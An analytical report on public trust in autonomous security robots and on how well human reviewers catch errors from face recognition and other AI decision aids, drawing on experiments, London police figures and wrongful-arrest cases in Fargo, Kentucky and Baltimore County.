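According to *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, a 2011 meta-analysis of many earlier studies found that people tend to trust robots more when the robots have more autonomy. It also warned that unexpected behaviour by a highly autonomous robot can severely reduce trust. The finding about autonomy seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' result, and with the survey experiment by Kreps and colleagues in which people preferred shared control to full autonomy.

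This may be partly because autonomy and ability usually go together. A robot that finds its own way around a building is more impressive than one that needs steering. Gallimore and colleagues note that, in the same meta-analysis, a robot's performance was the most important predictor of trust. If people are responding to performance rather than autonomy, autonomy should make little difference to trust when two robots behave identically.

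Fallahi and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to a robot they believe is autonomous. In their experiment, a humanoid robot called Pepper helped 33 people look after a friend's home and cat. The researchers told about half the participants that the robot was autonomous and the rest that a person was controlling it, though a person controlled it for everyone. Both groups followed its requests at similar rates. For example, 13 of 16 people who thought it was autonomous showed it their identification when it asked, as did 12 of 17 who thought a person was in control. The first group rated the robot as more sincere, but the groups' ratings of its reliability, capability and ethics did not detectably differ. With four ratings to compare and so few people, the difference in sincerity could be due to chance.

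The dormitory experiment had a similar result. Whether people thought the robot was autonomous did not detectably affect whether they helped it, although they were more likely to talk to it if they thought someone was controlling it (61% against 33%). Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a moderate effect, but they give no sign that people's actions depend much on autonomy when the robot does the same thing either way.

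How much people trust an autonomous robot also depends on its task. Fallahi and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis that found lower trust when robots carried out essential tasks without human supervision, and an experiment on clearing a table in which a medium level of autonomy was best for building trust. Clearing a table badly doesn't hurt anyone, but a guard robot with a strobe can injure a visitor whose badge has merely stopped working. Ye and colleagues' result suggests that people consider this kind of risk when they judge a guard robot's autonomy.

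Results also depend on whom researchers ask. Someone who works with a robot benefits from its autonomy, because a robot that needs less steering leaves more time for other work. A visitor facing a guard robot does not get that benefit and bears the risk of its mistakes. Studies of human-robot teams mostly measure the trust of people who work with robots, while questions about policy call for thinking more like a visitor. Both findings can therefore be right, and a security company's staff may come to like a more autonomous robot while the people it patrols among like it less.

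A direct test would have the same robot perform equally well at two levels of autonomy, and assign some participants to operate it and others to walk past it. For half of each group, the robot would be able to use force. If this explanation is correct, autonomy would reduce trust most among passers-by who encounter the robot when it can use force.

Outside a laboratory, most people would not know how autonomous a robot is. Marcu and colleagues showed 17 American interviewees photographs of a Knightscope K5 in places such as an airport and a playground, and the interviewees were unclear about how autonomous the robot was. None of them were Black, which is a serious gap in research on American policing. The researchers suggest telling the public from the start how much autonomy such a robot has. If passers-by can't tell whether a robot is making its own decisions, its uniform and manner may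 influence them more than its autonomy does.

### Short encounters with new machines

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and many people had probably never met a similar robot before. In the dormitories, people stopped to film the robot, and one student let it in only so she could post the video. This curiosity would fade if robots came to the door every evening.

It is less clear whether people would then become more careful. Booth and colleagues think trust in the robot might be fragile, and that students would probably have been much less helpful if they had heard of a break-in involving one. But they also point out that people may come to see refusing a robot as rude, and so hold the door even when they know the risk. Regular deliveries could strengthen that habit, since nearly every robot that asked to come in would really be bringing food.

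The participants who rated guard robots had even less experience to base their opinions on, because they only watched a video. Gallimore and colleagues chose onlookers deliberately, to measure public opinion without the bias of personal involvement. That is a reasonable way to find out whether voters would allow such a robot, but we learn little from it about how the man with the faulty badge would judge the robot.

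## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

A human reviewer prevents harm only if they notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested this mainly with faces, because they can choose pairs of photographs knowing whether both show the same person. Reviewers in these experiments miss many of the machine's mistakes. They also reject a fair number of its correct answers, so a person working with a good algorithm often does worse than the algorithm alone.

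### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software compares their photograph with those in existing passports, in case they already hold one under another name. An officer then checks the most similar faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based an experiment on this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*.

Commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned a list of the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

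Passport officers who used the software in their daily work got 48.1% of the lists right, and untrained participants got 47.6%. Answering "no match" every time would have scored 50% and caught no frauds. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail when colleagues suspect fraud, got 69.1% right.

The ordinary officers had worked for the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and those with longer service were no more accurate. Scores among all the staff ranged from 20% to 85%. The specialists missed as many true matches as everyone else, but they picked the wrong person less often, which is what matters for preventing wrongful arrests.

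### Anchoring on the machine's answer

Reviewers in the passport experiment received lists with no judgment about which face, if any, was a match. But an officer who receives a live facial recognition alert sees two faces and already knows that the software has matched them. This may lead to *anchoring*, the tendency to start from an early piece of information and adjust too little from it.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how being given an answer affected 343 adults in Maryland as they judged whether each of 12 pairs of similar faces showed the same person. Some participants saw the pairs without labels. The others saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people" and were told the label came from a computer or from another human. Half of these participants saw one label on a given pair and the rest saw the opposite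 label, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how much resemblance participants required before calling two faces the same, but did not detectably change how well they could tell faces apart. Telling officers to look harder may therefore not help much, because the label affects what they conclude from looking. Participants followed labels from a computer and from a human equally, although 18% said they did not trust other people to identify someone and only 8% said the same about computers.

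Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, compared how well people matched faces when a system's label was wrong and when the label indicated that the system had failed to reach a verdict. People generally did worse with the wrong labels. The researchers concluded that overruling an incorrect answer is harder than judging the faces without one.

Wrong advice has a similar effect on judgements about written evidence. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. About half of the participants gave their verdict before they saw the rating, and the rest gave it afterwards. In the last case, the rating contradicted the statements, and 66.2% of those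 who judged first reached the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the rating.

When asked to confirm or change the wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 people endorsed it, while 58 corrected it. The remaining 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, so the main effect of the bad advice was to make people unsure. This doubt doesn't necessarily protect anyone, because an unsure officer may still make the stop.

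Officials at work may be more compliant than participants in experiments. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, software that predicts which prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement does not prove that officials approve ratings without thinking, since most ratings may correctly predict that a prisoner will not reoffend.

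### When errors are rare

Half of the lists in the passport experiment contained a match, but White and colleagues cite an estimate that in practice about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. They also cite a laboratory study in which people became worse at spotting mismatched faces when only 10% of the pairs were mismatches. They expect real performance to be substantially worse than their own results.

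Better software can make each remaining error harder to catch. A review of automation bias, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a face-matching system improved from 95% to 99% correct, the reviewer would have a fifth as many errors to find but would probably catch a smaller share of them.

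*Putting a human in the loop* (2024) found that people supervising an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors (60%) than those with smaller errors (64%). Their corrections to the largest errors were also smaller. The study concludes that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake", a role that might justify having reviewers even if they let small errors pass. However, people can correct only the errors they notice, and a very wrong estimate may look no stranger than a slightly wrong one.

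The effect of rarity on police reviewers depends on the system's precision. If nearly all of its alerts are false, as in the earlier example of 9 correct alerts among 109, a bored reviewer is more likely to dismiss a wanted person than to accept an innocent one. If nearly all are correct, the reviewer may accept the occasional false one. A force that doesn't know its system's precision can't tell which mistake its reviewers are more likely to make.

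### Time pressure and hard cases

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher gave 129 people help from a simulated system and truthfully told them it would judge 92.3% of the face pairs correctly. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave their own answer, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one.

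The system's help raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still far below what the system achieved alone. Most of the shortfall came from participants ignoring good advice. When the system correctly contradicted them, they kept their own wrong answer about half the time. They replaced a wrong answer with the system's right one 1,513 times, and a right answer with the system's wrong one 138 times.

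On the pairs that the system got wrong, participants' final answers were worse than their first ones. The share of right answers fell by 31% when they had ten seconds to look, and by about 45% when they had two or five. The difference between time limits could be due to chance, because each participant saw only two system errors at each speed. Participants did change their answers more often when hurried, on 17.7% of pairs with two seconds and 14.8% with ten. An earlier version with a different set of faces showed the same pattern, but its effects were not statistically significant.

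People deferred to the system mainly when they were unsure. On the pairs that the system got wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time when they had been guessing and 6.7% of the time when they had said they were certain. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people also relied more on an algorithm when surgical masks covered part of the face. A hood or bad light would probably have the same effect. These conditions also make the software less reliable.

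### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may accept some kinds of wrong advice more readily than others. In an experiment by Green and Chen that Agudo and colleagues describe, people saw an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend. The prediction influenced them more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study public administration, call this pattern *selective adherence*.

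An average error rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose a reviewer rejects 95% of false alerts about white people and 85% of those about black people. If the two groups receive equal numbers of false alerts, the reviewer rejects 90% overall, but a false alert about a black person is three times as likely to lead to a stop as one about a white person. To discover this, a police force has to record the alerts its reviewers reject as well as the stops that follow from accepted ones.

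### Who follows the advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers about 20% of the time after receiving advice from an AI. The rate peaked at 25% among people who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding.

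Switching answers was not necessarily a mistake, though. Participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, with no time limit and only two possible answers, so they were nearly guessing and had little accuracy to lose by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers about half as often. They switched 8.5% of the time when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, while the civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the trials analysed.

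Kahn and colleagues think military education, including courses on AI, may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They identified 77% of the practice images correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. People who know the answer need less advice. If that is the main reason, a police force would gain more from hiring people who are good at recognising faces than from teaching its staff about algorithms.

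Some writers fear that people who use language models will stop forming their own judgements, which they call *cognitive surrender*. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) applies the idea to police officers, but it is a legal argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. The experiments on faces and aircraft used short labels and verdicts, whereas a language model can also give reasons in fluent prose. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, so the experiments may understate how much people would wrongly trust a language model.

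### What review does to 109 alerts

The face-matching camera in the earlier example found 9 of the 10 wanted people and raised about 100 false alerts. Suppose an officer now reviews every alert before anyone makes a stop. If *k* is the share of correct alerts that the officer keeps and *a* is the share of false alerts that he wrongly accepts, then

precision after review = (9 × *k*) ÷ (9 × *k* + 100 × *a*).

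An officer who keeps 95% of the correct alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones passes on about 8.6 correct alerts and 10 false ones, which raises precision from 8% to about 46%. If the officer rejects only half of the false alerts, precision rises to about 15%. The last two rows of the table use the rates from the experiment with labelled faces.

| Reviewer | Correct alerts kept | False alerts accepted | Precision |
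|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Keeps 95%, rejects half of false alerts | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |
| Keeps 95%, rejects 90% of false alerts | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Howard and colleagues, no label | 6.3 | 19 | 25% |
| Howard and colleagues, "same person" label | 6.5 | 25 | 21% |

The good officer spares 90 innocent people a stop, but slightly more than half of the people he sends colleagues to stop are still innocent. To raise precision to about 90%, he would have to reject 99% of the false alerts.

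Review also has drawbacks. The camera already missed one wanted person, and the good officer rejects about one correct alert in twenty. With face recognition, someone on the watchlist then walks on, though the police may find them another day. In a school, a reviewer with the same error rate would cancel one in twenty alerts about a real gun. Review also takes time: at the 18 seconds that the passport officers had for a list, 109 alerts would take about 33 minutes, and they would arrive at irregular intervals.

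The rows based on volunteers are only an illustration, because the volunteers had no training and judged deliberately difficult pairs. They would have wrongly confirmed alerts for 25 innocent people and rejected more than a quarter of the correct alerts. But the "same person" condition is closest to police practice, since a reviewer who receives an alert already knows that the software has found a match.

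### Faces that fool both

The calculation assumes that reviewers have the same error rate on false alerts in real use as on test pairs. Their error rate in real use may well be higher, because face-comparison software selects the strangers who look most like the person on the watchlist. As the software gets better at judging resemblance, the people it still wrongly flags will look more like that person.

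White and colleagues concluded that software searching a huge database finds more convincing lookalikes than people find in a small one. In an older experiment, where people picked the non-matching faces for the lists by hand, participants made errors on about 30% of the lists. Participants in the passport experiment made far more errors. Ageing explains some of the difference, since the older photographs of adult applicants were taken almost ten years earlier on average. But it can't explain why participants also did badly on lists that didn't include the applicant.

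Participants were also slightly more accurate with non-white applicants (52.3%) than with white ones (48.1%). Earlier studies had led the researchers to expect the reverse. They suggest that the software had more white lookalikes to choose from because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. If so, the effect in policing would depend on who is in the database. The software would find closer lookalikes among the members of a group that is over-represented in custody photographs, and reviewers would have more difficulty rejecting false matches to them.

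Review can lose much of its benefit when reviewers make the same mistakes as the machine. Suppose that 60 of the 100 false alerts are lookalikes and 40 are obviously wrong. A reviewer who rejects all 40 obvious errors but only half of the lookalikes accepts 30 false alerts. Precision is then about 22%, even if the reviewer rejected 90% of false matches in an easier test.

Howard and colleagues suggest developing algorithms whose errors are easier for humans to spot, which is a different aim from making fewer errors. Gun-detection cameras may already have this advantage by accident, because a person with a clear picture can easily spot errors like mistaking a clarinet for a gun. The advantage disappears if the picture shows only a small dark shape.

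### Changing what the reviewer sees

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the machine's answer should prevent anchoring. It does improve their first judgement, but the improvement doesn't always last once they see the answer. In the Spanish experiment, the share of people who were right fell from 66.2% to 43.2% after they saw the AI's wrong rating. The 43.2% was not detectably better than the 34.2% among people who saw the rating first.

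Agudo and colleagues repeated the test with 260 people and nine cases with clearer evidence. Of those who judged first, 31.3% gave correct final verdicts in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others. Participants in the time-pressure experiment also judged first, and also gave up many right answers.

Two other experiments that Agudo and colleagues describe had better results. Green and Chen asked people to estimate whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and those who made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, although some still did.

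A force could preserve the reviewer's first judgement by recording it and not letting the reviewer change it. Agudo and colleagues propose that the human decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle disagreements. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which statistically combining independent human and machine decisions gave better results than either alone. Both methods suit an investigation better than a live alert, where the reviewer knows the machine's answer as soon as the faces appear. A force could address this by mixing the alerts with pairs that the software had rejected, so that seeing a pair no longer implied a match.

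Showing reviewers a similarity score instead of a verdict may also help. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave Londoners the real output of a system that judged every pair of faces correctly. Only 10% of the pairs were mismatches. People were equally accurate with a score or with only "match" or "mismatch", but with only the verdict they leaned towards calling pairs a match and were too confident about the difficult ones. No participant equalled the system in either condition.

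Warning reviewers about AI errors is cheaper than redesigning their screens. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that a warning reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI system. The study found no evidence that the warning worked better for false alarms than for misses. The participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. A dispatcher who has read the same warning every day for a year might pay less attention to it.

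### Selecting, training and adding reviewers

White and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers by testing how well they match faces, because people differ greatly in this ability and the differences are stable. They did not test a selection scheme, but their results support one. Replacing a reviewer who scores 20% with one who scores 85% would improve accuracy more than years of practice appear to.

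The evidence on training is mixed. Earlier studies that White and colleagues cite found that telling people whether each answer was right improved their accuracy. Other studies found that some methods recommended in professional guidelines did not work. The specialist examiners' high scores don't prove that training works, since the examiners might have been better at the task before their training or have stayed in the job because they were good at it. Police reviewers also often lack the feedback that seems to help, particularly about the people they wrongly decided not to stop.

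A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose two officers each keep 95% of correct alerts and reject 90% of false ones, and both must agree before anyone makes a stop. If their errors are independent, about 8 correct alerts and 1 false one get through, and precision reaches 89%. If the same 10 lookalikes fool both officers, precision stays at about 45%, even though the force has doubled the work of review.

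Real pairs fall between these extremes. In a face-matching study that Howard and colleagues summarise, pairs did better than individuals, but no better than the stronger member could have done alone, or worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. The pairs decided together, so one person could talk the other out of a right answer. Having the two officers decide separately would prevent this, but it would not help when the wrong face looks right to both.

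Planting items with known answers among the real ones would show how well reviewers perform on the job. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into candidate lists to measure how often staff find them, but did not test whether this also keeps staff alert. It plausibly would, because staff would see matches more often. Police using an accurate system would also need to plant false matches, since accepting those is the more likely mistake. They would also need a reliable way to cancel a planted alert before an officer acted on it.

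## Police records and case reports

London's police publish how many faces their live facial recognition cameras scan and how many alerts turn out to be false. By those figures, the cameras rarely pick out the wrong person. Most of the best-documented wrongful arrests followed searches of stored photographs, and hardly anyone keeps comparable figures for such searches.

### Live facial recognition in London

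Deployments of live facial recognition cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). In The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, one of the force's directors says it scanned more than three million faces in the same period and recorded 10 false alerts. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces.

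If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at least 962 of 972 alerts were correct, a precision of about 99%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because some correct alerts don't lead to an arrest. There was only about one arrest for every 3,000 faces, so the high precision comes from a very low false alert rate rather than a large share of suspects in the crowd.

Other British deployments have had similar false alert rates. The Met's fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, raised one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Sussex Police claimed a perfect record in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The railway police had one false match in a London trial described by Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

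| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | About 3 | 962 |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon | 470,000 | 1 | About 2 | More than 100 |
| Sussex Police | 180,000 | 0 | 0 | Total not reported |
| Railway police trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | About 2 | None directly |

Sussex's perfect record doesn't show that its system is better than the Met's. At the Met's rate, scanning 180,000 faces would produce 0.6 false alerts on average, so a force would have more than a 50% chance of getting none.

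The rail trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests, although its false alert rate was as low as anyone else's. Cameras that rarely make mistakes can still be a poor use of money if few wanted people walk past them. The Met says crime fell by 12% around its Croydon cameras, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. The cameras may not be the reason, since there is no comparison with similar areas.

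### How the trials of 2016 to 2019 compare

The Met's cameras were far less accurate in the ten trials it ran between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of those trials and followed what happened to 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 alerts as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26. Four of those people disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 8 were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

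Only 8 of the 42 alerts, or 19%, were therefore verifiably correct. The Met instead said that its system made a mistake about once in every thousand faces. Both figures could be right. The hypothetical camera in the earlier example had a similar error rate per face, and only 8% of its alerts were correct.

The trials are also a rare measure of how well human review works in the field. If all 16 alerts that officers dismissed were false, officers caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or about half. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to presume they should intervene once the software flagged someone.

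Laboratory research suggests that reviewers will catch a smaller share of false alerts now that they are so rare. The Met's totals can't show whether this has happened. The force would also have to publish how many false alerts the officers in the van rejected and how many led to someone being questioned in the street.

### Who is wrongly flagged

Eight of the 10 false alerts involved black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

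Whether chance could explain the imbalance depends on who walked past the cameras. If false alerts were unrelated to ethnicity and about half the people scanned were black, at least eight out of ten false alerts would involve black people one time in twenty. This would happen less often if fewer of the people scanned were black. About one in seven Londoners is black. The share is higher in some of the places where the Met uses the cameras, but it would have to be very high for this result to be likely by chance.

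A real imbalance could come from over-representation of black people on the watchlist, so it would not prove that the software is worse at recognising black faces, though the effect on the person stopped is the same in either case.

### What the count leaves out

The Met decides for itself which alerts were false. After winning a court case about the cameras in April 2026, it reported 12 false alerts "last year" in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. This may differ from the figure of 10 only because the two cover different dates. A South West Londoner article, *Live facial recognition*, reports that the force scanned over 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests in the calendar year 2025. But by November 2026 the Met had not published an annual report for that year, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

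The security director of the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, testified that its facial recognition system had a false positive rate of around 10%. A former guard put the rate closer to 50% in a sworn declaration, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The guard said that staff regularly joked about the system, and that he could once tell at a casual look that a match with a confidence score of at least 99.7% was false. He may have remembered the absurd cases best, and the director had a reason to defend the system. An outsider can't determine the rate without reviewing the alerts.

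Even an accurate count of false alerts omits people on the list whom the cameras miss, so a stricter setting would improve the published figures while causing more misses. To measure misses, a force has to have people it knows are on the list walk past the camera.

The count also leaves out stops that follow a correct match but result in no further action. When The Straits Times watched a deployment in Victoria in 2026, officers stopped a man after an alert, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. The software had probably recognised the right man, so whether the stop was worthwhile depends on who belongs on the watchlist, which then held about 17,000 people.

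The Met stresses that no false alert has led to an arrest, but people can have a bad experience with the police without being arrested. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner whom the software wrongly identified in February 2024, says officers held him outside London Bridge station and asked for his fingerprints even though he had shown them identification. He took the Met to court and lost. One person had reviewed the match and another had met him in person, but by his account neither quickly corrected the mistake.

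### Robots and a self-driving patrol car

Machines that move around in public have produced much less evidence than cameras. In September 2023, New York's police began a trial of a Knightscope K5 robot in the Times Square subway station. It cost about nine dollars an hour and worked from midnight to six in the morning. It recorded video and had a button passengers could press for help. It couldn't use stairs, so it never reached the platforms, and police officers had to accompany it. The police withdrew it in February 2024.

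The K5 seems to have failed because it wasn't useful enough, not because it harmed anyone or because passengers refused to trust it. It had few decisions to make, so the trial revealed almost nothing about autonomy. The trial did show that a robot saves no police time if it needs an officer beside it, a drawback of human oversight that laboratory experiments leave out.

San Francisco's politicians reacted more strongly to robots with no autonomy. In November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme circumstances, probably with an explosive charge. Senior officers would have had to authorise each use. After a week of protest, the board reversed its decision by the same margin and sent the policy back to a committee.

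The reversal suggests that keeping a human in the loop doesn't by itself make a police machine acceptable. People who objected may have feared that killing from a distance would become too easy, or may not have trusted the police with that power. They may also have imagined an autonomous robot, since the coverage often used the phrase "killer robots".

Miami-Dade's twelve-month trial of a self-driving patrol car was due to finish in October 2026, but no results seem to be public yet. It will be hard to tell whether the car achieved more than an ordinary car with a camera unless the results include figures for what staff did with its video and what happened in similar areas that had no self-driving patrol car.

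### Kenwood High School: a cancelled alert

The Baltimore County search over a bag of crisps took place at Kenwood High School on the evening of 20 October 2025. A 16-year-old was sitting outside after football practice when Omnilert's camera software mistook the bag for a gun. The alert went to the school and to the district's safety staff, who cancelled it within two minutes.

The principal did not notice the cancellation. She reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered the student to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon, and then found the bag.

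After the safety staff had done their job, at least two people could still have prevented the search. The principal could have checked whether the alert was still active, and the school's officer could have asked whether anyone had confirmed it. Neither check required skill at recognising guns. But a principal who believes a student has a gun has good reason to call for help at once, and an officer has good reason to take a principal seriously.

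Omnilert said afterwards that the process had worked as intended. The reviewers' part did, but the purpose of having reviewers is to stop armed police from responding to a bag of crisps. The simplest remedy would be to tell the principal only about alerts that reviewers have confirmed, as ZeroEyes does, though this would delay a warning about a real gun by a minute or two. Sending cancellations as prominently and as widely as alerts would avoid that delay.

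### Angela Lipps: a lead that became a warrant

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. In September 2026, she sued the city of Fargo and one of its detectives for $10 million. The following allegations come from her lawsuit, as summarised by Wendela in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*.

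A woman used fake identification to steal money from banks around Fargo. An investigator in the neighbouring city of West Fargo ran a facial recognition search, which returned a social media photograph of Lipps as a lead. The search matched her photograph to a fake ID used in the thefts, not to a confirmed image of the thief. A thief can put someone else's face on a fake ID, so even a perfect match might identify another victim.

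Detective Lucas Heck of the Fargo police received the lead and asked for an arrest warrant. Lipps says that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance footage and that no witness from the banks had identified her. Federal marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent nearly four months in jail in Tennessee awaiting extradition, then about two more in North Dakota.

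Her lawyer then produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors dismissed the charges and she got out on Christmas Eve, having lost her home, car and belongings.

If this account is right, the detective could have avoided the arrest by comparing Lipps with the footage or by finding out where she had been. Police often can't establish a suspect's whereabouts quickly, but here they had months. Nobody seems to have checked the evidence that cleared her until her lawyer did, which suggests that an arrest can make further checking feel less urgent, even though a mistake is most harmful at that point.

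### Osorio v. Kilmer: the Kentucky ruling

In early November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered the arrest of a man who alleges in a lawsuit that it was based only on a face match. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, details the alleged facts.

On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, and he left. The security cameras recorded his face clearly. Detective Ryan Kilmer confirmed that the licence was a forgery, then ran a still from the video through facial recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a picture from a Facebook profile under another name.

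The case file does not explain why Kilmer decided that both pictures showed Osorio. In images attached to the lawsuit, Osorio and the suspect are both black men with facial hair, but they differ in head shape, hairstyle, features and complexion. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer stated that he had found Osorio's photograph "using investigative tools" and that it matched the video, but he did not mention AI.

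On that basis, a court issued a warrant. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025. He spent just over two weeks in custody, including his transfer to Kentucky, before he got bail. (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024.) A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

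The Florence police already had a policy that treated a face match as guidance that could not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without further investigation.

Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to decide the case in his favour before hearing any evidence. A valid warrant normally defeats a claim of false arrest, unless an officer obtained it by knowingly or recklessly making false or misleading statements without which there would have been no probable cause. Meredith found that Osorio's allegations met this test. Apart from the photo match and the phrase about tools, the complaint described the crime but not who had committed it.

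Kilmer relied on an earlier case in which failing to verify information did not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith replied that the information in that case came from an FBI file, and that failing to check the FBI's work is different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI's. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech reports.

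The detective also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal liability unless they broke clearly established law. No previous case had established that relying only on facial recognition was unconstitutional, but Meredith thought the principle was obvious enough without one. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by is a bank robber, and then seeks a warrant for the first person who gets a yes. He wrote that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but that trusting it unquestioningly is not very different in principle.

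That comparison is unfair to the software if it is about accuracy. A good face match is evidence, and the Met's figures suggest that it can be very strong evidence in the right conditions. But Meredith objected to a detective who exercised no judgement of his own, and that objection would still apply if the software were much better. The person who issued the warrant was also a human check on the software, but could not act as one without knowing that it had been used.

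The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggest. Meredith had to assume Osorio's version was true, and said Kilmer might still win immunity if the evidence showed otherwise.

### West Midlands Police: a match that never happened

In October 2025, officials in Birmingham banned supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. They relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence report mentioned a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place.

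The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that his force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from an internet search. In January 2026, he corrected himself, saying an officer had got the false information from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

Anyone who looked up the fixture could have found the error in a minute. An officer put the error into the report, which then went to supervisors and the officials who made the decision. Each of them may have assumed that someone earlier had checked it. Nothing in the report marked the text as a chatbot's work, so even a reader who distrusted AI had no reason to be suspicious.

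Copilot was only one cause of the ban. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's case and concluded that officers had looked for evidence to support a decision they already favoured. People with that motive are poor reviewers of AI output because they mistake false statements that help their case for useful findings.

### No check, an ignored check and an unheard one

In the West Midlands, nobody checked the machine's output. If the lawsuits are accurate, nobody in Florence or Fargo did more than glance at two photographs. More reviewers might help, but Florence already had a rule requiring further investigation, so a rule isn't enough without a way to enforce it.

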